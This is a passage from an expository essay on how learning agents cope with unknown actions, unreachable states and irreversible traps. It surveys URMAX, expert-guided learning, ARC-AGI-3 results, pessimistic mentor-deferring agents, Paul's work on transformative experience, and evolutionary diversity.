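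3. If nothing contradicts the guesses, it follows the plan it has found for a long, fixed period.
4. It raises all four guesses by 1 and starts again, forever.

The last step addresses Brafman and Tennenholtz's worry that an agent whose first guess at the upper limit is too low may never explore enough to correct it. URMAX raises its guess even without evidence that the guess is too low. The guess eventually exceeds the true limit, and from then on the agent explores as thoroughly as it should.

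The agent never finds out when that moment has come. If the true values are all 100, its plan is probably near the best possible once the guesses reach 100, but it will still test 101. Its rewards may be poor during that test, and the long period in step 3 is meant to keep such tests from lowering the average.

### What "eventually" leaves out

URMAX ends up near the best possible long-run average without knowing the upper limit. This is consistent with the earlier results, in which not knowing the limit unavoidably led to high regret, because regret is the total reward the agent loses along the way, whereas losses that eventually stop don't affect the long-run average. For example, an agent that loses 1 at every step for a billion steps, and then acts perfectly, has a regret of a billion. After a trillion steps its average loss is only 0.001, and it keeps falling.

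URMAX relies on this heavily. Suppose all four guesses have reached 10 and the agent wants to come within 0.1 of the best average. Under the paper's formula, it then follows its current plan for about 1.6 × 10²⁶ steps before it tries a guess of 11. If the highest reward is 50, 40 such rounds remain, each longer than the last. Halpern and colleagues prove that the total time is at most a fixed power of the true upper limit and the other quantities, but an agent that doesn't know these quantities can't calculate how long that is.

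For an agent with a limited life, exploring is worthwhile only if a discovery comes early enough to make up for the reward given up while searching. Suppose each attempt to explore replaces a pull worth 0.5 and has a 5% chance of finding a hidden lever. The agent should expect to make 20 attempts, giving up a total reward of 10. It then needs 100 pulls to make up for this if the hidden lever gives 0.6 per pull, but only two if the lever gives 10. So even when discovery is certain in the long run, an agent with a few hundred pulls left has to judge how large the missing reward could be.

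### Where the discovery probability comes from

The theorem takes D as given. URMAX needs the whole sequence D(1, 1), D(1, 2) and so on before it starts, and Halpern and colleagues call these the agent's subjective probabilities. It is hard to see how an agent could know its chance of finding something without knowing what it is looking for.

The agent can calculate a minimum probability of discovery in one case, when it is searching a finite set of possibilities that it understands. Suppose a control pad allows 1,000 combinations of buttons and at least one useful combination is still missing. A random test then finds one with a probability of at least 1/1,000. This minimum is enough for URMAX, because a cautious figure only makes it search longer, here for about 6,000 attempts in each of ten states. An agent that can remember which combinations it has tried would do better to go through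 them in order and finish after 1,000. Halpern and colleagues give learning to fly a helicopter as an example of a search over a finite set, once the range of each control is divided into steps.

But an agent that can list every combination has thought of them all and just doesn't know which are useful, so its ignorance is a known unknown. The agent that has never thought of looking behind the panel has no such list, and can't count the options it is missing.

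Failures alone don't reveal D either, since they look the same whether nothing is left to find or the search is hard. Suppose an agent thinks it equally likely that one action is missing or none. After 60 failures, an agent that assumes a 5% chance of finding a missing action on each attempt should put the probability that one exists at about 4%, which gives it good reason to stop. After the same 60 failures, an agent that assumes a chance of 1/(t + 1)² on attempt t has learned very little. It should still put the probability at about 34%, and further failures can never bring it below a third.

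Experience of similar searches can help, much as past surprises helped to estimate the chance of a new outcome. But the record is biased, because an agent knows how long its successful searches took and can't tell how many of its abandoned ones would have succeeded. The theorem seems to replace an assumption about how large rewards can get with one about how well hidden they are, so it still requires an assumption about the unknown.

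### A robot that found its own ways of walking

In *MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics*, Rong, Halpern and Saxena (2020) applied the model to a simulated humanoid robot about 45 centimetres tall with 20 joints. The robot had to get from the centre of an arena to its edge, five metres away, and its reward was the distance it gained. An action was a sequence of four target positions for the joints, lasting about half a second, and it counted as useful if it moved the robot without making it fall over. At first, the robot knew only how to return slowly to a sitting position.

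A continuous movement allows infinitely many actions, so the programmer has to decide how finely to divide it. The best actions can be left out if the division is too coarse. A driver can take a gentle bend with a few rough turns of the wheel, but drifting round a sharp one depends on precise timing. Dividing the movement too finely makes the list of actions impossibly long. Rong and colleagues treat the fineness as another unknown. In their theoretical version, URMAX tries the coarsest level with its lowest guesses, then adds finer levels and higher guesses in turn, so it eventually reaches every combination.

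In the experiments they ran URMAX at fixed levels. They tested two levels with random search, and gave the robot hints from a human expert in a third condition. The hints included the directions in which certain joints move when people walk, a ready-made action for standing up, and the information that the mirror image of a useful action is probably useful too. The expert also suggested dividing the ankle's movement more finely, because small differences there decide whether the robot falls. Each condition had one trial of 24 hours:

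| | Random search, 2 positions per leg joint | Random search, 3 positions per leg joint | Expert hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential actions | 17 million | 282 billion | 6.6 trillion |
| Useful actions found | 131 | 89 | 180 |
| Best average gain per action | 4.3 cm | 6.8 cm | 8.4 cm |

The robot found more than 15 ways of reaching the edge without falling. A program that tried random sequences of actions for the same length of time found none, and never got the robot further than 34 centimetres. A program that looked for useful actions and then repeated each one found only one way, which was very slow. URMAX's best gait was a backwards walk, which Rong and colleagues had not expected.

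They put its speed at 0.084 metres per second, about a quarter of the best known for this robot. But their results give the same figure in metres per action, and an action takes half a second, so the true speed may be twice as high. The finer search improved the quality of the best action. It found fewer useful actions, 89 against 131 in their figures, although they write that it found more.

Each condition had only one trial, so we can't tell how much of the difference was luck. It makes sense that the hints helped, because in the theory an expert keeps the discovery probability, D(1, t), from falling below a fixed number, however many attempts have failed. The time needed then depends on the number of useful actions rather than the billions of potential ones. But this benefit depends on the quality of the expert's hints. When the hints were bad, the robot did worse than with random search.

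### Learning from someone who knows more

An expert can also tell an agent directly about things it is unaware of. The agent in *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness*, by Craig Innes and Alex Lascarides, asks an expert about a missing variable when its rewards don't fit its current model. The expert can help in two other ways.

First, the expert can interrupt to say that a different action would have been better in the last step. If that action is new to the agent, the agent adds it to its list. The expert interrupts only if some time has passed since its last advice and the agent is performing poorly, meaning either that its loss compared with the best policy is above a set tolerance or that it has failed to finish the task in a reasonable time.

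Second, the agent can learn from advice that seems contradictory. Suppose the expert recommends an umbrella on one occasion and advises against it on another, and the two occasions look identical to the agent. Because it trusts the expert, the agent concludes that the occasions differed in some way it can't see. It asks what the difference was, and the expert might mention rain.

After such a discovery, the agent keeps the relative probabilities of its old explanations, much as reverse Bayesianism recommends, and gives a small share of the probability to versions that involve the new variable. It also leaves its estimates of value unchanged at first, as if the new variable made no difference. Innes and Lascarides prove that, if every variable matters to the best policy, the agent's average loss eventually falls to the expert's tolerance or below, whatever the agent was unaware of at the start.

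They tested this on two standard problems. In the smaller one, a robot fetches coffee for its owner and gets wet if it goes out in the rain without an umbrella. The problem has six variables and four actions, but the robot starts out aware only of whether its owner has coffee and of how to move. In the larger one, a factory has to shape, paint and connect parts to the quality that customers demand. This problem has 14 variables and 14 actions, which make 774,144 combinations of state and action. The agent starts with four of the actions and one variable, whether the parts are connected, so at first it treats connecting them as the only goal.

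In both problems the agent learned the best policy, on average over 50 runs of 1,000 steps for the coffee robot and 20 runs of 10,000 steps for the factory. An agent that discarded its earlier learning after each discovery also learned the best policy, but more slowly.

The results for different levels of expert tolerance are the most relevant to an agent that may be missing rewards. With a very tolerant expert, the coffee robot typically never learned that it could fetch an umbrella, because it was already doing well enough for the expert to leave it alone. The umbrella would have added only a little reward, but the robot could not have known that.

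An expert of this kind solves the problem of the unknown D because the agent no longer has to search. But someone other than the agent must know all the actions, all the variables and the value of the best policy, since otherwise nobody could measure how far the agent falls short. Innes and Lascarides also assume that the expert is never wrong. The approach suits an agent learning from someone who already knows the task, but not the first agent to explore a new place, because it has no expert to ask.

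### States that may be out of reach

An agent's list of states can also be too long. Programmers often describe a state by combining variables, such as a car's position and speed, and some combinations may be physically impossible. In *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes*, Ronan Fruit, Matteo Pirotta and Alessandro Lazaric (2018) studied agents that don't know which states on their list they can reach.

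An agent is in a corridor where it gets a reward of 0.5 at each step. Its map shows a room behind a stiff door, and it thinks the room may give 1 at each step forever. Each time it pushes the door, it gives up one step's reward. If the room is unreachable, an optimistic agent that cares about its long-run average reward will push forever, because no number of failures proves that the door can't open, and any chance above zero of a permanent gain outweighs the reward lost by another push. Its regret then grows in proportion to time.

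The agent could instead push less and less often. To keep its regret growing only like ln t when the door is locked, it can push only about ln t times in the first t steps. But suppose the door opens once in 1,000 pushes on average. The agent would make its thousandth push after about e¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, and would lose 0.5 at nearly every step until the door opened. Fruit and colleagues prove that no algorithm can achieve logarithmic regret in such environments without first incurring regret in proportion to time for an exponentially long period.

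Their own algorithm allows regret to grow like √T, apart from logarithmic factors. It stops treating an action as a possible way to reach an unvisited state once the agent has tried that action often enough. An agent that pushes about √t times in t steps makes its thousandth push after about a million steps, far fewer than e¹⁰⁰⁰.

The door resembles the lever with the rare prize and involves a similar trade-off. But here the agent knows how high rewards can go and is uncertain only about whether any path leads to rewards that high. That uncertainty alone is enough to rule out fast learning.

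### Games that don't state their goal

In all these models, the agent can see the rewards it receives. ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games for testing AI systems, takes away most of this information. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, explains that the agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of legal actions, but gets no rules, no stated goal and no reward for partial progress. OpenAI's *how two settings tripled our arc agi 3 scores* adds that the agent can't see its score, only each new frame and the level it has reached. The agent therefore has to find out what is worth doing, and moving up a level is the main sign that it has guessed correctly.

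The score depends on how much exploring the agent needs. The organisers tested about 500 members of the public and set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who completed it. A score of 100% means completing every level of every game in no more actions than the baseline.

AI systems improved at this quickly. Zeng and colleagues report that the best verified score of a leading model was 0.51% when the games came out in March 2026 and 7.78% in July. In September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between moves, and 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it wrote. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that, in the organisers' results of 4 December, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with preserved reasoning and 70.3% with notes only. Claude Fable 5.2 has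 the highest notes-only score, at 81.2%.

At its highest setting, and with its reasoning preserved, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The organisers had wrongly expected AI systems to need far more exploration than people even after they learned to finish the games.

The successful systems all form explicit hypotheses about the game and test them. Zeng and colleagues have the model write its theory of the game as a program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan. The agents in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) try a few actions at a time and keep files of the rules they have confirmed and the hypotheses they have ruled out. They scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard while running offline on a single graphics processor. These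 records matter because, as with the phone's power button, each failure improves the odds of the next attempt only if the agent remembers it.

In some of these games, awareness also grows during play. ARC Prize observed this in a test where GPT-6 Astra could write and run code while playing a maze-like game. GPT-6 Astra started with a program for finding its way around, then added rules for combat, and later added a model of moving patrols.

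These results are good evidence that an agent can discover an unstated goal with little exploration, but the games make discovery likely. Every game has a goal that people with no special training can reach, so the discovery probability in the earlier model is high by design. ARC Prize notes that the games are deterministic and closed-ended, unlike the real world. A player who finishes the last level also knows that there is nothing more to find, whereas an agent at the machine could always wonder whether there is another panel.

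The goals may also be easier to think of than they seem. Although they are unstated, a system trained on a vast amount of human writing has already encountered mazes, locks, keys and guards, so it can look for the familiar kind of goal that applies. The organisers are preparing a successor, ARC-AGI-4, for early 2027. According to Faisal, its tasks will require new ideas, not just the application of known ones.

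## Exploration that cannot be undone

If an agent pushes a stiff door and it doesn't open, the agent loses one step's reward and can then go back to what it was doing. Some actions can't be undone. Suppose the left lever always gives 0.5 and the agent has never pulled the right one. The right lever may give 1 every time, or it may break the machine and make every later reward 0.

The agent learns nothing about the right lever by pulling left, so it can only choose when, if ever, to pull right. Suppose it has a million pulls and uses the first n on the left lever. If the right lever is good, the agent loses 0.5n by waiting. If the right lever breaks the machine, the agent loses 0.5 on each of the remaining 1,000,000 − n pulls. The two losses add up to 500,000 for every n, so one of them is always at least 250,000. Choosing n at random doesn't help, because the average losses also add up to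 500,000. Even though the agent knows the reward range and has considered both possibilities, its regret in at least one of them grows in proportion to the total number of pulls.

A broken machine is a trap, meaning a set of states that the agent can't leave. An agent with 100 pulls left risked at most 0.5 by trying an ordinary new lever, but it risks all 50 if the lever can break the machine. Overlooking a possible loss is also more serious. An agent that overlooks an ordinary loss eventually discovers it and switches levers, but switching doesn't help after a loss that ends all reward. Optimism is especially dangerous here because an optimistic agent pulls the untried lever at once.

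If the agent could assign a probability to the trap, this would be an ordinary decision. With many pulls left, it should pull right if that probability is below one half. But it can't estimate the probability by sampling, because it can't sample again after a bad outcome.

Much of the theory of reinforcement learning avoids the problem by assuming ergodicity, which means that an agent can get from any state to any other under a suitable policy, so every mistake is recoverable. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) argue that this assumption is riskier than most simplifications. A method that relies on noise being normally distributed often does only slightly worse than it should when the noise isn't normal, but one that relies on every mistake being recoverable may fail catastrophically when some are not.

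### Why a thorough learner destroys itself

A weaker standard is asymptotic optimality, which only requires the agent to eventually do as well as possible from whatever situation it is then in. An agent can meet this standard even after breaking the machine, because every policy then earns 0 and is therefore optimal. Cohen and colleagues prove that an agent guaranteed to meet even this standard in a broad enough class of environments can't stay safe.

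Their class contains every environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate, including environments that change over time. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. They also make a "No Heaven" assumption, under which the agent's expected future reward in its actual environment never approaches the maximum. The agent may sometimes receive a reward of 1, but not nearly all the time.

Suppose the agent has pressed a red button seven times, gained nothing, and decides never to press it again. Everything it has seen is consistent with an environment that matches the real one until the eighth press and then gives the maximum reward of 1 forever. If the agent were in that environment, it would never get this reward, so it would not be asymptotically optimal there. To be asymptotically optimal in every possible environment, it therefore has to press an eighth time, and by the same argument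 a ninth, and so on forever. The argument also applies to any plan of finite length, if the plan starts from a recognisable situation that keeps recurring.

If each press has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, the agent has less than a 1% chance of surviving 459 presses and no chance of surviving infinitely many. More generally, the theorem shows that, with probability 1, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event is inaccessible if, for any fixed chance above zero, the agent eventually stops getting recognisable opportunities to cause it with at least that chance. Cohen and colleagues call an agent incapacitated if its own destruction has become inaccessible. They prove a slightly weaker version for agents that only have to be optimal on average over time.

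The theorem gives no timetable, so destruction might come after a trillion steps. The result also isn't alarming in a harmless environment. As Cohen and colleagues concede, nobody would call a chess program incapacitated because it can't destroy itself. They argue that an advanced agent in the real world is different, since even a pen gives a person the means to self-destruct, and an agent without any such means has lost most of its abilities. This empirical claim is plausible, but the mathematics doesn't establish it.

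An agent can also avoid this risk by giving up the guarantee of asymptotic optimality. One of the three authors in effect did this as a boy, when he wondered whether he could fly if he leaped from somewhere high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tested it, though it bothered him that he might be missing something enormous.

An agent that maximises expected reward under its own beliefs can refuse in the same way. In one of the paper's examples, one action always gives 0.5 and the other gives 0 until some unknown step, after which it gives 1. The agent starts with a probability of 1/2 that this step never comes, and discounts future rewards by 10% a step. Trying the uncertain action at the start is worthwhile, with an expected value of 0.5875 against 0.5. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, the probability that it will never give 1 rises to 102/103. Another try is then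 worth at most about 0.455, so the agent never tries the action again, even if it starts giving 1 at step 1,000.

The imaginary environment attracts the agent because real rewards fall short of a known maximum. An agent that knows no maximum can always imagine a reward better than those it gets, so it seems to have even less reason to stop exploring.

### Letting a mentor explore

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. Mentee is more likely to defer to the mentor when it expects to learn more by watching. In the long run, it performs at least as well as the mentor, and its chance of deferring falls to zero.

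In a test on a simulated grid of 100 cells, each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 at every step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee outperformed both its mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps. Its advantage came from the mentor's knowledge, which an agent entering a new place alone would not have.

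Mentee can still enter a trap when it acts on its own beliefs, because those beliefs may be wrong about situations the mentor never encountered. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent designed to address this danger.

### Planning for the worst plausible world

The pessimistic agent keeps a list of world-models, which are complete hypotheses about how its environment responds to actions, and updates their probabilities in the ordinary Bayesian way. Before each action it does the following:

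1. It takes the most probable models, in order, until their total probability exceeds a fixed share β.
2. It finds the policy whose expected reward is highest under whichever of these models is worst for that policy.
3. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and calculates how well the mentor would do in that world.
4. It defers to the mentor if this figure exceeds its own worst-case figure by more than a random positive margin, or if its worst-case figure is 0. Otherwise it follows its own policy.

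Suppose the left lever is known to give 0.5 and the agent has three models of the right one:

| Model of the right lever | Probability | Average reward from always pulling it |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.90 | 0.8 |
| Fair | 0.07 | 0.6 |
| Breaks the machine | 0.03 | 0 |

An agent that maximises expected reward values the right lever at 0.762 and pulls it. With β at 0.95, the pessimistic agent considers only the good and fair models, finds a worst case of 0.6, and also pulls the right lever. With β at 0.98, it must also consider the trap, so it stays with the left lever. It still sometimes defers to the mentor, because the mentor might do much better. If the mentor pulls the right lever and gets 0.8, that rules out the trap, and the agent can then pull the lever itself.

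Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, while its chance of deferring to the mentor falls to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. In their example, choosing heads gives a reward of 1, choosing tails gives 0.5, and the mentor decides by flipping a fair coin. In the long run the agent chooses heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is.

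Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened. For any such event, consider a model that matches the true environment until the event occurs and then predicts a reward of 0 forever. Until then, this model fits the evidence as well as the truth does, so the agent can't rule it out. If β is high enough to keep the model under consideration, causing the event has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent does something else or defers. This reverses the red button argument, in which the agent had to keep pressing because the evidence could not rule out an environment where pressing led to paradise.

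The chance that the agent is ever the first to cause the event, without the mentor choosing the action, is at most

(1 − β)/w

where w is the probability that the agent initially gave to the model with the penalty. Nobody has to tell the agent what the event is or that it would be bad. But if w is one in a million, β must be at least 0.99999999 to bring the bound down to 1%. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, which should make the true model and its variants more probable. If this raised w to 0.05, a β of 0.9995 would be enough.

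The guarantee requires the agent's list to include the true environment and the versions that add a penalty. Cohen and Hutter achieve this by including every model that a program could run within certain limits of time and memory. The list therefore includes a model containing the catastrophe, even if the designers never thought of it. Calculating with such a list is intractable, and a practical agent with a shorter list would have unknown unknowns of its own. The method also needs a lowest possible reward, here 0, because without one there may be no worst case to plan for.

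A pessimistic agent avoids good surprises as well as bad ones, because finding a lever behind a panel is also an unprecedented event. As β approaches 1, the probability that the agent ever does something the mentor would never do falls to zero, at least if a program within the same limits could tell which actions those are. If the mentor never opens panels, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will leave a lever worth 10 undiscovered. It can make better use of what the mentor tries, but its range of experience depends on the mentor. A lower β allows more initiative, but only because the agent then ignores some of the less probable disasters.

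### Becoming a parent

People face such choices too. Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, argues that nobody can rationally decide whether to have a first child by imagining what it would be like. She compares a prospective parent to the philosopher Frank Jackson's character Mary, who knows all the science of colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Until Mary leaves, she can't know what seeing red is like, so she can't know whether she will feel joy or terror, or how strongly.

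Paul calls such an experience epistemically transformative, because a person can learn what it is like only by having it. Parenthood is often personally transformative as well, meaning it changes what the person cares about most. Someone who chooses by comparing what the two lives would be like has to assign a value to each, and Paul argues that they have no rational way to do this for parenthood. Choosing to remain childless on this basis is no more rational, because it depends on the same comparison. Her argument doesn't cover people who decide for other reasons, such as the effect on the environment, if those reasons outweigh what the experience would be like.

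A person who can't value the outcomes can't plan for the worst, because they can't say which outcome is worst. Paul's example is Vegemite, an Australian spread. A visitor who has never tasted anything like it can list "delicious" and "disgusting" as outcomes but doesn't know how strong either reaction would be. The pessimistic agent can plan for the worst only because each of its models already assigns a number to every outcome.

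Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, reply that people can estimate how good an experience is without knowing what it is like. Someone who has never been tortured can rationally refuse an offer of a few dollars to undergo it. Similarly, they argue that Mary would have good reason to enter a fairground closet offering a rare experience for free if thousands of customers had all said they greatly valued it. They add that Paul's argument would rule out far too much, since even accepting a first date has some chance of leading to parenthood.

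This seems right about torture and the closet, where the testimony is unanimous. Parents disagree more, and their testimony is also harder to rely on if having children changed their values. Paul (2019) imagines someone deciding whether to become a vampire, and asks whether anyone should make an irreversible choice on the word of others. Existing vampires may be delighted, but the person deciding is not yet a vampire and may not share their values.

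Steele and Stefánsson (2022), in *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning*, concede more to Paul. They agree that a prospective parent doesn't know what all the possible experiences are, let alone how likely each one is. A new parent might discover a kind of tiredness that still allows a person to function, or learn that their child's sociability affects how much they enjoy spending time with other people. Steele and Stefánsson treat such discoveries as awareness growth, and add a catch-all to the decision for whatever the person can't yet describe.

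They then propose that a person value it by asking how someone with the same preferences and beliefs, but greater awareness, would judge the outcome. If the person is unsure, they should average the possible judgments, weighted by probability. Suppose a prospective parent thinks there is a 60% chance that their more aware self would value the unforeseen part of parenthood at 0.8, and a 40% chance that it would be −0.7. The parent should now value it at 0.48 − 0.28 = 0.2. This simple average applies if the person expects only their awareness to grow, expects the probabilities of the outcomes to stay the same, and doesn't mind which values they end up with.

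The rule connects present values with expected future ones, but the person still has to arrive at the 60%. Steele and Stefánsson suggest looking at similar people who have already made the choice, and recalling how surprises turned out in comparable decisions. For example, the unexpected effects of interfering with nature may usually be bad, while those of changing career may be moderately good or moderately bad. This answers Paul's claim that there can be no rational basis for a value, though it helps less when a choice has few precedents.

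Becoming a parent also usually changes what people value, not just what they are aware of. Steele and Stefánsson reply that people should defer only to possible future selves who are more enlightened, and that surely everyone has some confidence that they will become such a person. But the prospective parent has to judge now which changes would be enlightening. Someone who values their career above everything may see a future self who has lost interest in it as either wiser or damaged, and should defer to that self only if they see it as wiser. An agent at the levers doesn't have this problem, because its measure of reward stays the same.

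Even a good estimate can be wrong, and a parent can't go back to being childless. Someone deciding whether to have a child can learn from other people's experience, but can't try parenthood on a small scale first.

### Keeping many variants

In *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*, Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) argue that biological evolution copes with unforeseeable events better than a single carefully trained agent does. They use "Knightian uncertainty" more loosely than Knight did, to mean roughly unknown unknowns. Machine learning researchers usually collect the problems they can anticipate, train one policy on them and hope it generalises. Evolution instead produces many variants and removes those that fail.

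They compare each lineage of organisms to a bet on how to persist. New variants keep replacing failed ones, and because organisms are part of one another's environment, each new adaptation puts unplanned pressure on other organisms. Evolution can also change anything about an organism, including how it learns. A lineage can still fail however long it has lasted. Trilobites, for example, thrived for over 200 million years before they died out.

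Lehman and colleagues use an unfamiliar mushroom to illustrate the danger of relying on generalisation. Its size and thickness may lie between those of mushrooms the agent knows to be edible, so a trained network might classify it as safe. The agent would still do better not to eat it, because the species is new and a mistake could be fatal. Animals have evolved fear and caution, which can keep them from taking such risks. Using many copies of one trained policy adds another risk, since hundreds of identical self-driving cars could all fail on the same day in the same rare weather.

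Some of their evidence about AI is out of date. They cited language models' difficulty with the ARC puzzles, but leading systems have since learned ARC's unfamiliar games in fewer actions than people need. This weakens the claim that trained systems can't cope with novelty, but it is weak evidence about traps, because a player survives losing a game.

Diversity solves the two-lever problem for a group. Suppose 100 agents each have the same kind of machine and a million pulls, and one of them pulls the right lever first. If its machine breaks, the group loses 500,000 out of a possible 50 million, or 1%. If the lever is good, the other 99 agents lose 0.5 each while they wait to find out. The group's loss is small in both cases, whereas a single agent had to risk a large one.

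However, the agent that pulled first may have lost everything. Evolution can survive such a loss because it continues through other lineages, but the strategy failed for the trilobites. Successes are also easier to notice than failures. Lehman and colleagues give the example of zebra mussels, which reached the North American Great Lakes in ships' ballast tanks in the late 1980s and spread rapidly, but any species that arrived the same way and died out would have attracted little attention.

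A single agent can copy part of the strategy if it can divide what it stands to lose. It might send an expendable probe through a door, or keep a reserve, as an aeroplane carries more fuel than its planned route requires. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) recommends combining optimisation for known unknowns with an open-ended search for novelty for unknown unknowns. Neither a reserve nor a varied population helps if the loss is large enough to destroy all of it. For example, if pulling the right lever brings down the building, the other 99 agents are lost too, however different their policies are.
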